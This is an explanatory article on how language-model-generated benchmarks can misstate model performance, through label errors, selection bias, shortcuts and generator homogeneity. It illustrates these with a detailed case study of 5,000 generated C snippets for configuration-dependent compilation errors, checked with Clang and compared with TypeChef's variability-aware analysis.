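# Do benchmarks generated by language models overstate how well models perform?

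## How a generated benchmark can misstate performance

A benchmark is a set of test instances with recorded correct answers, which researchers use to measure how well a model does a task. For language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the instances may be exam questions, pieces of code with bugs, or customer requests. People traditionally collected these instances or wrote them by hand. In a generated benchmark, a language model, called the generator, wrote some or all of them. The evaluated model is the one being tested. Its score is meant to reflect how well it performs on real cases, which are naturally occurring instances such as the bugs programmers make or the questions patients ask.

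*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024 and found that 31.2% used items written by a language model. The paper treats the items in any benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. This helps explain how a generated benchmark can misstate performance, because a model can do very well on a sample that only loosely resembles the larger set.

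### Why people generate test instances

Real cases are often scarce, or private, like a hospital's patient records or a company's code. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models write questions from a structured summary of a field's topics and terms. They point out that an organisation could build tests from confidential material in the same way without exposing it.

Language models also write questions faster and more cheaply than experts do. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) generated multiple-choice questions for about half a US cent each, in under half a minute.

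Once a benchmark is public, its questions leak into the text developers use to train later models, which can then score well by remembering the answers. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, cites the science benchmark SciEval, on which GPT-4 answered 65% of the publicly available physics questions correctly but only 26% of freshly generated ones. The fresh questions may also have been harder, so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

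*YourBench* (2025) describes software that turns documents into questions. Using a few Wikipedia pages per subject, the software generated new versions of seven subject tests from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, for under $15 in total. Eight models scored lower on the new questions than on the originals, but their ranking stayed the same.

*AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) went further and adjusted the difficulty of the test to how models performed. An agent writes a scientific data-analysis task, a model attempts it several times, and a judge model checks whether the task has a well-defined answer and how often the attempts succeeded. If the task is too easy or too vague, the agent rewrites it. Average accuracy on the resulting benchmarks was 22.4 percentage points lower in computational biology and 25.5 points lower in materials science than on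 the human-made benchmarks the system started from.

So generated benchmarks do not always overstate how well models perform, but neither comparison used real cases. *YourBench* compared its questions with an older exam, and the low scores in AutoSciBench result largely from a procedure that keeps revising a task until models fail it.

### Scoring a model on 100 instances

Suppose a benchmark consists of 100 short programs, 40 with a bug and 60 without, and the evaluated model has to say which is which. (The numbers are invented.)

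| | Model reports a bug | Model reports no bug |
|---|---|---|
| Bug present (40 programs) | 32 | 8 |
| No bug (60 programs) | 6 | 54 |

Accuracy is the share of all instances that the model gets right, (32 + 54)/100, or 86%. Precision is the share of its bug reports that are correct, 32 of 38, or 84%. Recall is the share of the bugs that it reports, 32 of 40, or 80%. Specificity is the share of the bug-free programs that it passes as clean, 54 of 60, or 90%.

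Another 100 programs of the same sort would give a slightly different accuracy. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* instances, the usual approximation is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the accuracy above, this gives 86% ± 7 points, or roughly 79% to 93%. Recall was measured on only 40 programs, so its interval is wider, 68% to 92%. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmark papers they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

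The interval accounts only for sampling error. If a generator writes the wrong kind of program, testing on ten thousand of its programs will produce a very narrow interval around the wrong score.

### Four sources of error

A label error is an instance whose recorded answer is wrong. It usually lowers a strong model's score, because the model gives the right answer and is marked wrong. Suppose that 10 of the 100 programs above, chosen at random, have the wrong label, and that a model truly judges 95% of programs correctly. Its measured accuracy will be about 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 86%, which is nine points too low. A model that truly judges 60% correctly will score about 58%, which is two points too low.

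Yuan and colleagues checked 80 of their generated questions by hand and found three with wrong labels and three with no correct option, a defect rate of 7.5% even after they had added several safeguards. When they first added two steps in which the generator checks its own answers, the error rate of the evaluated models on the hardest mathematics questions fell from 62.8% to 51.5%. They attribute the drop to wrong labels having lowered the earlier scores. That is plausible, but the checks may also have steered the generator toward questions it could solve itself, which would reduce the error rate too.

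A benchmark can also seem hard because its questions are broken. Zheng and colleagues had models write 16,669 questions, of which 14,893 passed their quality filters. Generators with more rejected questions also tended to write questions that were worse at separating strong models from weak ones, which led the researchers to suspect that many "hard" tests are hard because they are invalid or ambiguous. The correlation (−0.62) is only weak evidence because it is based on six generators.

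Label errors generally lower scores, but they raise a model's score when the generator records a wrong answer because of a misconception that the model shares. The model then earns a point for giving the same wrong answer.

**Instances unlike the real cases.** Selection bias is a systematic difference between the instances in a benchmark and the real cases, and it can raise or lower a score. Suppose 70% of real bugs are of a common kind, of which a model finds 90%, and the other 30% are of rarer kinds, of which it finds half. Its true recall is 78%, but on a benchmark where 95% of the bugs are of the common kind, it would score 88%. A benchmark made up mostly of the rarer kinds would understate its recall.

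The benchmark with the inflated score includes every kind of bug, so its coverage, meaning the share of real cases (by frequency) whose kind is represented, is complete. Its score is still ten points too high because the proportions are wrong. Precision is even more sensitive to proportions. The model in the table had a precision of 84% when 40% of the programs contained a bug. If only 4% of real programs do, the model will correctly report 32 bugs and raise 96 false alarms among 1,000 of them. Its precision falls to 25%, with recall and specificity unchanged.

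**Generated problems can be valid but too easy.** A generated bug can belong to the right category but be easier to find than a real one, because it sits in ten lines of code instead of a long function. This raises every model's score. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) found that models did better on generated reading-comprehension material than on human-written material, even though the generated material was mostly valid. A common cause is a shortcut, which is a surface feature that predicts the correct answer without the skill under test. For example, a generator might habitually name the faulty variable `temp`. Inspecting instances one at a time will rarely reveal a shortcut, since each instance looks fine on its own.

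When a model is evaluated on questions it wrote, the phrasing may be familiar to it, and its answers will tend to match the ones it wrote for the benchmark, including the mistaken ones. This advantage, called self-bias, raises that model's score but not the scores of other models. Some researchers avoid it by not evaluating the model that generated the questions. *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (2025) describes medical-diagnosis questions written with GPT-4.1. The researchers excluded that model from the evaluation, even though their own checks had shown no measurable self-bias.

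### Absolute scores and rankings

Whether these errors matter depends on how the benchmark is used. A hospital deciding whether a model is safe to use needs an accurate absolute score, such as whether the model misses 2% or 20% of dangerous drug interactions. A developer choosing between three models only needs to know how they rank.

A generated benchmark can rank models correctly even when their scores are badly wrong. *YourBench* ranked models exactly as the original MMLU subjects did, with a rank correlation of 1, but gave them lower scores. Yuan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.967 between the accuracies of 12 models on their generated questions and on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Adding 15 points to every model's score would leave that correlation unchanged, so it cannot show that the scores are accurate. Such correlations are nevertheless often the main evidence offered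 for a generated benchmark. A high correlation is also easier to reach when the models differ widely in ability, which is when a buyer least needs help choosing between them.

Random label errors do comparatively little harm to a ranking. Yuan and colleagues argue that if two models do equally well on the defective items, the defects shrink the gap between them without reversing it. In the example above, the true gap was 35 points and the measured gap was 28. Because the gap is smaller, it takes more items to tell two close models apart.

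The other errors are more serious because they can distort comparisons between models. Easy instances push all scores toward 100%, where a real difference of ten points may shrink to one and fall within the confidence interval. Selection bias favours whichever model is good at the over-represented kind of instance. Self-bias distorts the ranking most directly, because a few extra points for one model can place it above a better one.

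### Why generated instances come out alike

Selection bias matters because generators, as people usually use them, produce a narrow range of instances. Someone who wants 1,000 buggy programs typically sends much the same prompt 1,000 times. Unless the prompt includes the earlier results, each call starts afresh, so the model cannot adjust for the 600 off-by-one errors it has already written. In each call, the model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of the prompt and draws one, so a continuation that is far more probable than the rest comes up nearly every time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an extreme case in which more than 94% of calls returned the same option, even though the prompt called for an even choice among several.

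The clearest measurement comes from *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), which gave 105 language models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of replies. For 20 categories, Parikh compared the models with people, using the first answers US undergraduates gave in an older psychology study. On average, the top answer made up 69% of model replies and 36% of human ones, and the models' replies were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Only 31% of the people named oak first. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of the people but appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers, so a benchmark about fruit written this way would include almost no oranges.

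The human comparison is loose, because the students were a narrow group, listing as many examples as they could, around 2004. One-word answers are also very different from test instances, although the favourites were about as dominant when Parikh dropped the one-word instruction. The result is still hard to dismiss, both because the effect is large and because of a further check against word frequency. If the models had picked among their answers in proportion to how often each word appears in ordinary text, the favourite would have taken about 12% of replies on average, but it took 63%. The output therefore does not simply reflect how common things are in writing, and it cannot replace data on how common they are in the world.

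Training explains part of this. Parikh tested open models at successive stages of their development. In one, OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers matching the other models' favourite rose from 23% to 54% during supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a raw text predictor on example conversations. Later stages changed little. Some of the rise came from the model learning to answer questions at all. The raw model already ranked the favourite first in most categories, so fine-tuning seems mainly to have strengthened an existing preference.

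The evidence is more disputed for longer text. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) asked models for 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests. It reported that in 79% of cases, one model's responses had an average similarity above 0.8 on a numerical measure of meaning. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objected that this threshold is too easy to pass, because 20% to 32% of response pairs that expressed different ideas also passed it simply by answering the same request. Some excess similarity remained after correcting for this. The second paper also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. Neither study measured how often people make the same comparison, which is a very old one.

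When Yuan and colleagues simply prompted GPT-4o mini for questions, the vocabulary was less varied than in each of the three human-written benchmarks they imitated. Assigning each question random attributes in the prompt closed that gap for mathematics. It did not improve a separate measure of whether different questions test different abilities, on which the generated questions had already matched the human-written ones. A developer can therefore make a benchmark's wording more varied without making its content more varied.

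Asking models for something unusual produces more variety, but most answers are still the same few. When Parikh asked an earlier panel of 44 models for "an unusual fruit", the number of different answers rose from 4 to 12, but durian made up 44% of the replies and the top three fruits made up 84%. A developer who asks a generator for rare bugs may well get the same few well-known ones repeatedly.

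## Five thousand generated C snippets and the real errors they cover

A developer who wants more variety can show the generator real errors to imitate. Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues did roughly this for C, the language of Linux and much other low-level software, in *An Empirical Study of Foundation Models for Variability-Induced Compilation Errors* (2026). They gave a language model 30 small faulty programs, about half of them modelled on bugs from real projects, and had it write 5,000 more. They then ran every one through a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can execute. Their later audit of the benchmark shows how much of the original variety survived.

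### Errors that appear only under some settings

Large C programs can usually be built in many versions, because whoever builds the program can switch optional features on or off. Each feature has a named switch, called a macro, and lines such as `#ifdef M2` and `#endif` mark the code that depends on it. Before compilation, a preprocessor removes the code for disabled features. A complete set of choices is called a configuration, and the same program can compile in most configurations but fail to compile in a few.

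BusyBox, a collection of Unix utilities for embedded systems, once contained an error of this kind. Gheyi and colleagues reduce it to two macros, and a slightly shorter version looks like this:

```c
#if defined(M1) && defined(M2)
struct info { const char *name; };   /* defines a type */
#endif

#ifdef M2
struct info userinfo;                /* uses that type */
#endif
```

Two macros give four configurations.

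| M1 | M2 | Code that reaches the compiler | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | neither block | compiles |
| on | off | neither block | compiles |
| on | on | the definition and the variable | compiles |
| off | on | the variable without its definition | fails |

The definition requires both features, but the variable requires only M2, so the program breaks only when M2 is on and M1 is off. A compiler reports the problem if someone builds that configuration, but it checks only one configuration per run. Ten independent features give 1,024 configurations. *Variability Bugs in Highly-Configurable Systems* (Abal, Melo and colleagues, 2017) counted 16,490 features in Linux, so nobody can build every configuration.

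Such errors do get into finished code. Abal and colleagues collected 98 bugs that occur only in some configurations. A compiler would have reported 42 of them in the right configuration, but Abal and colleagues conclude that neither the programmers who wrote the code nor the maintainers who accepted it had built that configuration. A model that could spot these errors by reading the code would therefore be useful, but researchers have few real examples to test one on.

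### From 30 seeds to 5,000 snippets

Gheyi and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5.2 a prompt containing 30 example programs, called seeds, and asked for snippets with and without compilation errors. The 5,000 generated snippets are 4 to 25 lines long, with a median of 16. In January 2026 the researchers compiled each snippet under every combination of its macros with the C compiler Clang, and used the result as the correct answer regardless of whether the snippet was meant to contain an error. They counted a snippet as faulty if at least one configuration failed to compile, which gave 2,665 faulty snippets and 2,335 that compiled in every configuration. Compiling the snippets guards against label errors, but it doesn't test whether they resemble real faulty code.

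The 30 seeds come from an earlier study, *Evaluating the Capability of LLMs in Identifying Compilation Errors in Configurable Systems* (Albuquerque, Gheyi and Ribeiro, 2024), which tested three chatbots of the time. The researchers based six seeds on errors that Larissa Braz and colleagues had found in real systems, and adapted ten from bugs that Abal and colleagues had collected. They wrote the other 14 themselves, so almost half of the seeds have at best an informal connection to a real error.

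The seeds are small, at 4 to 33 lines and one to five macros each, but Albuquerque and colleagues assigned them 15 error labels. Undefined functions occur in seven seeds and undeclared variables in six, while eight labels, such as mismatched quotation marks or a `continue` statement outside a loop, apply to one seed each. Some seeds have nested conditions, and some have "undisciplined" conditions, which begin or end partway through a statement or declaration.

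The 30 seeds that the generator imitated were also fairly easy. They have 103 configurations between them, of which 40 fail. In 2024, ChatGPT-4 identified 38 of the 40 and Le Chat Mistral identified 31. Gemini Advanced 1.5 did worse, finding all the errors in only 16 of the 30 seeds. Albuquerque and colleagues warned that simplifying the original code might have made the errors easier to find.

Every seed is faulty, so ChatGPT-5.2 had no correct program to work from when it wrote the correct half of the benchmark.

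### What the catalogues contain

The ten adapted seeds come from a catalogue, a published collection of real errors sorted by type. It began in 2014 with *42 Variability Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, for which Abal, Brabrand and Wąsowski searched the kernel's history of more than 400,000 recorded changes, or commits. They first used keywords to find commits that mentioned features or altered conditional code, which left tens of thousands. They then searched those for signs of a bug fix, such as "oops" or "memory leak". They read the remaining candidates by hand and stopped at 42 bugs because the sample was by then diverse enough to answer their research questions.

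The larger 2017 catalogue adds bugs from BusyBox, the Apache web server and Marlin, which is software for 3D printers. For each of the 98 bugs, Abal and colleagues worked out which configurations trigger it and wrote a short program that reproduces it. A compiler would report 42 of them: 25 declaration errors (such as undeclared variables), 10 type errors and 7 cases of dead code (such as unused variables), which normally produce only a warning. The other 56 include memory leaks, crashes and wrong results, which appear only when the program runs. So only about 35 of the 98 are the kind of error that the 5,000 snippets test.

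The catalogue is good evidence that a type of error occurs, but weak evidence of how often. It includes only bugs that somebody noticed, fixed and described in words that matched the searches. Abal and colleagues preferred commits with a detailed message and few modifications. They gave low priority to very complex commits, meaning those that had more than about ten changes or affected especially intricate parts of the system. In the 2014 study, they said that any numerical conclusion about the wider population of Linux bugs would be "unsound", and the 2017 paper repeats the warning. Coverage depends on how often each type of error occurs, so this catalogue alone cannot establish it.

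The short programs are also much easier to understand than the originals. Abal and colleagues estimate that their simplified version of one Linux bug takes a few minutes to understand, while a bug in the kernel itself normally takes many hours. They caution that a tool that finds a simplified bug may not find the real one. Seeds adapted from this catalogue had therefore lost much of their difficulty before they were given to ChatGPT-5.2.

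The other real errors come from studies of new analysis tools. Flávio Medeiros and colleagues developed one technique for finding syntax errors in configurable C code and another for finding undeclared variables. Albuquerque and colleagues say that some of their examples correspond to bugs from that work. Braz and colleagues built a tool that examines the files a programmer has changed and the macros that the change affects. All of these techniques found errors in real projects, but Abal and colleagues searched by hand because a tool can find only the kinds of error it was designed to detect.

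### Do the snippets cover the real errors?

In the first version of their paper, Gheyi and colleagues acknowledged that unrepresentative snippets could make models look better than they are. They replied that they had modelled the dataset on error patterns that earlier studies found in real systems, generated further examples to cover the well-known classes of error, and checked every snippet with a compiler. They described the faulty snippets as similar to bugs in existing repositories.

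That argument works only if the error patterns survive two steps, from the catalogues to the seeds and from the seeds to the snippets. An audit in the current version of the paper found that much was lost in the second step.

The researchers compared the 15 seed labels with the compiler's first error message for each faulty snippet, after removing details that vary from one snippet to the next. Seven labels had a plausible counterpart among the messages and eight had none. The count may be slightly too low, since this method misses any error that only ever appears as the second message. The count also doesn't reflect how often each label occurs. The seven matching labels could make up anywhere from about a fifth of all label occurrences in the seeds, if they are the rarest, to about three quarters, if they are the most common.

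The code's structure narrowed even more. The 5,000 snippets follow only 45 abstract templates, about 111 per template. No two snippets are exact duplicates, but the audit found 382 highly similar pairs. No snippet has nested conditions, an undisciplined condition, or a condition that combines several macros. The seeds included nested and undisciplined conditions, so these disappeared during generation.

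The BusyBox error that opens the paper could not appear in the benchmark in its original form, because its first line combines M1 and M2. A simpler version could appear, in which the type depends only on M1 and the variable only on M2. That program still fails only when M1 is off and M2 is on. The benchmark can therefore contain errors that involve two features, but only if each condition uses a single feature.

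There is some evidence that the missing structures are the harder ones. ChatGPT-4 missed an error in only two of the 30 seeds, and both have nested conditions. Albuquerque and colleagues identify only four seeds with nesting. If the misses were distributed at random, both would be among those four only about 1.4% of the time. This is only two mistakes by one old model, and Le Chat Mistral found both errors, but it suggests that a benchmark without nesting will give too high a score.

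Repetition also makes the score less precise than it looks. With 5,000 independent snippets, the 95% confidence interval around a score of 94% is less than one point either way. If all the snippets from one template were equally easy or hard for the model, the benchmark would in effect have only 45 independent test cases, and the interval would be about seven points either way. The actual interval is somewhere between these two.

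Gheyi and colleagues kept no record linking snippets to seeds, and they could not reconstruct one from the surviving data, the order of the snippets or their structure. As a result, no one can tell whether ChatGPT-5.2 imitated all 30 seeds evenly or drew mainly on a handful. The missing record also makes it impossible to calculate separate scores for snippets based on real bugs and snippets based on the 14 seeds that the researchers wrote. Using one seed per prompt and saving its number with each result would have avoided the problem with almost no extra effort.

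The current version of the paper no longer relies on the coverage argument. Gheyi and colleagues now say that the generator may have transformed, simplified or merged the original patterns, and that the snippets should not count as naturally occurring bugs. They also studied real project files, but inserted most of the bugs themselves. The first version's discussion of validity did not mention the repeated templates or the missing links to the seeds.

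### The headline score

The main model evaluated was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model that anyone can download. It was prompted to list the configurations that fail, explain why, and correct the code. An empty list meant that the snippet compiles in every configuration. The model was right about 4,706 of the 5,000 snippets (94.1%).

| | Model reports an error | Model reports no error |
|---|---|---|
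| Faulty (2,665 snippets) | about 2,595 | about 70 |
| Compiles everywhere (2,335 snippets) | about 225 | about 2,110 |

The four counts follow from the total and the rounded rates in the first version of the paper, so each may be off by about five. They give 97% recall, 92% precision and 90% specificity.

The first version reported a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90, and interpreted both as measures of how well the model detects errors. But if the model had missed 10% of the faulty snippets, those misses would make up about 267 of its 294 mistakes, leaving about 27 false alarms and a precision of 0.99 rather than 0.97. The published rates do fit if the "positive" cases are the snippets that compile. The model therefore rarely misses an error and more often reports one that is not there, the opposite of what the first version implied. In the current version, Gheyi and colleagues state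 that a faulty snippet is the positive case.

Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash showed the same tendency on a sample of 357 snippets. It identified all 190 faulty ones but also reported errors in 20 of the 167 that compile, for an accuracy of 94.4%.

### A rule that scores 100%

The audit also found that all 2,335 snippets that compile contain a conditional `#define`, and none of the 2,665 faulty snippets does. In C, `#define` creates a macro or gives it a value. A conditional `#define` takes effect only under certain settings, because it sits between lines such as `#ifdef A` and `#endif`. A script that searched for this pattern would score 100% without analysing the code, about six points more than GPT-OSS-20B.

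Gheyi and colleagues could not establish how the pattern arose. The rules of C don't explain it, since a conditional `#define` does not make a program correct. The seeds don't explain it either, since only three of the 30 contain a `#define` and all 30 are faulty. In the short programs that Abal and colleagues wrote, the directive has the ordinary purpose of enforcing a dependency between features. With no correct program to imitate, ChatGPT-5.2 may have kept writing correct programs in the same way, much as the models in Parikh's study kept naming oak.

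The danger is greatest for a model trained on the benchmark. In the first version of the paper, Gheyi and colleagues suggested using the snippets to fine-tune models that detect compilation errors. Such a model could learn to look only for `#define`, and would then score perfectly on held-out snippets but fail on real code.

The researchers did not train GPT-OSS-20B on the snippets, so it could not learn the pattern from their labels. The pattern could help it only if it already tended to classify code with a conditional `#define` as sound. Its mistakes suggest that it did not, since about 225 of the 294 were false alarms, all on snippets that contain the directive.

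Gheyi and colleagues tested this directly in July 2026 with a counterfactual audit, which changes the suspected cue and checks whether the model's answers change. They made two edited versions of each of 200 snippets. The cue edit reverses the pattern. In a faulty snippet, it adds a conditional `#define` that does nothing, so that the snippet looks like one that compiles. The sham edit is a comparable change that leaves the pattern intact. It serves as a control, because a model may change its answer after any edit, even an irrelevant one.

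The researchers then compiled all three versions of each snippet and kept only snippets whose versions failed in exactly the same configurations, so the correct answer was the same for the original and both edits. Finally, they tested GPT-OSS-20B on the snippets in 1,200 calls, an average of six per snippet, which is enough to run each version twice. Because the model's answers are partly random, repeated calls show how often its answer changes on exactly the same text.

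A model that followed the `#define` rule would have changed its verdict after every cue edit. GPT-OSS-20B changed its verdict about as often after cue edits as after sham edits or when shown the same snippet again. The audit therefore rules out heavy reliance on the shortcut.

A small effect could have escaped notice. Suppose the directive determines the verdict for 1.5% of snippets. A random sample of 200 would contain three such snippets on average, and none about 5% of the time. Even three changed answers would be hard to distinguish from the model's ordinary inconsistency. But an effect of that size could add at most 1.5 points to the headline accuracy, so it would not matter much.

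Other gaps are more important. The audit tested only one model, so it provides no evidence about Gemini 3.6 Flash. It took place six months after the main evaluation, and the model's weights or the software running it may have changed, even though its name had not. It also tested only one pattern. Because the 5,000 snippets were built from 45 templates, other features probably also distinguish the faulty snippets, and the model could be responding to those.

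The rest of GPT-OSS-20B's output is better evidence that it was reading the code, because looking for a `#define` would not help it identify which configurations fail or correct the faulty code. Of the configurations it named, 84.7% did fail. It named only 52.1% of all the failing configurations, but the prompt had asked for no more than a minimal set that it could justify. Its answers covered 99.4% of the failing configurations when it gave a general condition, such as "A on" for every configuration in which A is on, but only 29.5% when it listed complete configurations one by one. It also produced corrected code that compiled in every configuration for 1,930 of the 2,665 faulty snippets.

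The correct snippets are still not representative, because they all contain the same device, whereas real code that compiles takes many forms. The model's false-alarm rate of about 10% was measured on these snippets, so its rate on ordinary correct code could be higher or lower. Since most code that a programmer checks is presumably correct, the model's precision in practice would depend heavily on that rate.

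## What checking with a compiler and with TypeChef establishes

The snippets differ from real code in several ways, but their labels are hard to dispute, because each label comes from running a compiler. For every snippet, Gheyi and colleagues ran Clang once for each possible combination of macro settings. For the BusyBox example, one of the four runs would look like this:

```
clang -std=c99 -c snippet.c -UM1 -DM2
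```

The flag `-D` switches a macro on and `-U` switches it off, so this run tests the configuration that fails. `-std=c99` selects the 1999 version of the C standard, and `-c` tells Clang to compile the file without linking it into a program. Each snippet has one to five macros, and so 2 to 32 configurations. Testing every configuration in the benchmark would take about 62,000 runs.

### What counts as a failure

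When a program finishes, it returns a number called an exit code, which is zero if the program succeeded. The researchers counted a configuration as failing only if the Clang compiler returned a nonzero exit code. They recorded warnings separately, because a compiler that prints a warning still produces its output.

With this method, nobody has to judge whether a piece of code is faulty. *Differential Testing for Variational Analyses* (Kästner, 2017) recommends the same approach for checking tools that analyse many configurations at once. With up to about ten on/off options, or 1,024 configurations, an ordinary tool can run on every configuration, and its results serve as the correct answers. Kästner used it to test a program that translates the Linux kernel's configuration rules into logical formulas. Some test files came from older projects, whose developers had written the expected answers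 by hand, and some of those answers turned out to be wrong.

The labels are still specific to one compiler and one language standard. For example, the line `static initialized;` declares a variable without giving its type. Early C assumed the type was `int`, but the 1999 standard dropped that rule. According to GCC's porting guide, GCC only warned about such lines through version 13 and rejects them in version 14. Clang began rejecting them by default in version 16, as James (2022), in *[clang] 2bb86b6*, recorded in its release notes. A snippet with no other fault would therefore be labelled faulty with a recent compiler and correct with an older one, even if both used `-std=c99`. Clang reported a missing type in some of the snippets that GPT-OSS-20B wrongly passed, so a few labels might change with an older compiler.

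The procedure has two other limits. It does not link the code, so Clang accepts a call to a function that is declared but never defined. It also treats every combination of settings as possible, but real projects forbid some. If BusyBox allowed M2 only together with M1, nobody could build the configuration that fails. Kästner describes spending much time on errors reported in Linux that no one could reproduce, because the tool's model of the permitted configurations was inaccurate.

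### Warnings that the model took for errors

Because Clang gives a reason for each failure, the researchers could break down the model's 94.1% accuracy by type of error. They sorted the snippets by the first error message or, if there was none, by the first warning.

| Clang's first message | Snippets | Correct verdicts | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in a declaration or type | 1,291 | 95.2% | 57.9% |
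| Error in a name, such as an undeclared variable | 1,071 | 99.7% | 84.1% |
| Error in an expression | 303 | 99.0% | 93.1% |
| Warning only: macro defined twice | 309 | 29.8% | – |
| No message | 2,026 | 99.6% | – |

The 309 snippets in the fourth row contain something like this:

```c
#ifdef B
#define D 1
#define D 2
#endif
```

Clang warns that D has two different definitions but still compiles the code. GPT-OSS-20B correctly accepted 92 of these snippets and reported an error in the other 217, which make up nearly all of its 226 false alarms. All 20 of Gemini 3.6 Flash's false alarms were of the same kind.

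The model's false-alarm rate is about 10% overall, but it is 70% on snippets that redefine a macro and 0.4% on the rest. Such snippets make up 13% of those that compile. If they made up 1% of real code, and nothing else changed, the false-alarm rate on real code would be about 1.1%. In this respect, the benchmark may well make the model look worse than it is.

It is also debatable whether the model was wrong about these snippets. The C standard forbids redefining a macro with different contents. WG14, the committee that maintains the standard, made this explicit in *Defect Report #089* (1993), which replaced "may be redefined" with "shall not be redefined". Clang, however, only warns and then uses the new definition, and GCC's *Undefining and Redefining Macros* describes the same behaviour. The prompt asked whether the code compiles under a standard compiler, so the researchers were right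 to mark the model's answers wrong. But if the reference tool had rejected everything the standard forbids, those 309 labels would be reversed and the model's accuracy would be 96.6%.

The model did not consistently apply the stricter reading either. In five runs on a sample that included 20 of these snippets, it passed 3, 9, 5, 4 and 11 of them. In one case it correctly explained that a double definition violates the standard but normally produces only a warning.

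The same snippets also distort the comparison between code with few and many conditional regions (blocks of code between `#ifdef` and `#endif`). Accuracy was about 88% on snippets with one region and 99% on those with seven. But every snippet that compiles and has three regions or fewer contains a redefined macro, while all 998 snippets with six or seven regions compile. The model's recall hardly varied with the number of regions. Gheyi and colleagues therefore warn against reading the rise in accuracy as a sign that code with more regions is easier to analyse. Like `#define`, having six or seven regions is a surface feature that predicts the label.

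### Which configurations fail

The verdicts so far are about whole snippets, but the compiler runs also show which configurations fail. GPT-OSS-20B reported failing configurations in two ways, which scored very differently. Suppose a snippet has macros A, B and C, and fails whenever A is on. The answer "A on, B off, C off" covers only one of the four failing configurations, while "A on" covers all of them.

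The researchers expanded each general condition into the configurations it describes and pooled the results over all snippets.

| Form of the answer | Snippets | Failing configurations | Share of these covered | Share of reported configurations that fail | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete configurations | 2,128 | 9,119 | 29.5% | 93.5% | 48.4% |
| General condition | 693 | 4,850 | 99.4% | 80.5% | 78.8% |

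The 29.5% is low largely because the model was asked for a minimal set. General conditions cover far more but sometimes too much, as when the model writes "A on" for an error that also requires B to be off.

If the researchers had accepted only complete configurations and rejected the general conditions as badly formatted, the model's overall coverage would have fallen from 52.1% to 28.1%. Clang's results are the same in both calculations. A reliable reference tool determines which configurations fail, but researchers still have to decide how to score an answer that gives a general condition instead of complete configurations.

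A stricter rule also lowers the score. The model identified the exact set of failing configurations, or correctly reported that there were none, for 73.7% of the snippets, about 20 points below its accuracy on the yes-or-no question.

### Repairs that compile but may be wrong

The researchers counted a repair as successful if the model had reported an error and its corrected code compiled in every configuration. GPT-OSS-20B successfully repaired 1,930 of the faulty snippets (72.4%). It missed the error in 68 others, and its new code for the remaining 667 failed to compile in at least one configuration.

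One failed repair concerned the line `int x = abc;`, in which `abc` was never declared. The model correctly identified the problem and added `int abc = 0;` above the line. Clang rejected this because `x` is defined outside any function, so its starting value must be a constant, and `abc` is a variable. The compiler check was useful here because someone reading the code could easily have accepted the repair.

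But a repair can compile and still be wrong. The BusyBox example would compile in all four configurations if a programmer defined the type whenever M2 is on, declared the variable only when both macros are on, or deleted the variable. With M1 off and M2 on, only the first of these changes leaves the program with a `userinfo` variable. Whether the program needs one depends on what M2 is for, which Clang cannot determine.

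In a real project, programmers could run tests to see whether the feature still works. In the complete example snippets that Gheyi and colleagues print, `main` only returns zero, so there is no behaviour to test. The researchers therefore say that the model restored compilability and avoid calling its repairs correct.

They did check whether each repair kept the original macros. Of the 1,930 successful repairs, 745 changed the set of macros, nearly always by one. Such a change alters the options available to whoever builds the program, though it may sometimes be justified. The 1,185 repairs that kept their macros cover 44% of the faulty snippets, and even these may have changed what the program does.

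Repeated attempts widen the gap between how often the model's repairs compile and how often they are correct. On a sample of 190 faulty snippets, the model's success rate ranged from 69% to 75% across five runs, but for 172 snippets (90.5%) at least one attempt compiled. A developer who kept asking until a repair compiled would raise the measured success rate, but the compiler would be just as likely to accept a repair that deletes a feature as one that preserves it. Gemini 3.6 Flash got 182 of the same 190 snippets (95.8%) to compile in a single run, but its repairs may also have deleted features.

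### How TypeChef analyses many configurations at once

Running a compiler on every configuration works for a file with five macros, but a file with 20 would need about a million runs. TypeChef, a research tool, avoids this by analysing all the configurations together. Kästner, Giarrusso and colleagues used it to parse the Linux kernel for one family of processors, a version with 6,065 features (*Variability-Aware Parsing in the Presence of Lexical Macros and Conditional Compilation*, 2011).

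They illustrate the method with a fragment in which a macro has two possible values:

```c
#ifdef A
#define X 4
#else
#define X 5
#endif
2*3+X
```

TypeChef's first stage keeps both values of X and attaches a condition to each, whereas an ordinary preprocessor would keep only one. TypeChef's output at this stage is the sequence `2`, `*`, `3`, `+`, `4` (if A is on), `5` (if A is off).

The second stage, the parser, works out the grammatical structure of this sequence. It reads the first four symbols once, because they are the same in every configuration. At the `4`, it splits into two branches, one for configurations with A on and one for those with A off. Each branch reads its own number and skips the other. The branches then rejoin, producing a single structure that ends in a choice between 4 and 5. The parser decides when to split by calling a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a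 set of logical conditions can all be true together.

The parser saves work by rejoining its branches early. If 20 features each affect a different part of a file, the parser splits briefly in 20 places, while a compiler would have to process the whole file about a million times to cover every combination. In the worst case the work still grows exponentially, but Kästner and colleagues found that most real code is manageable.

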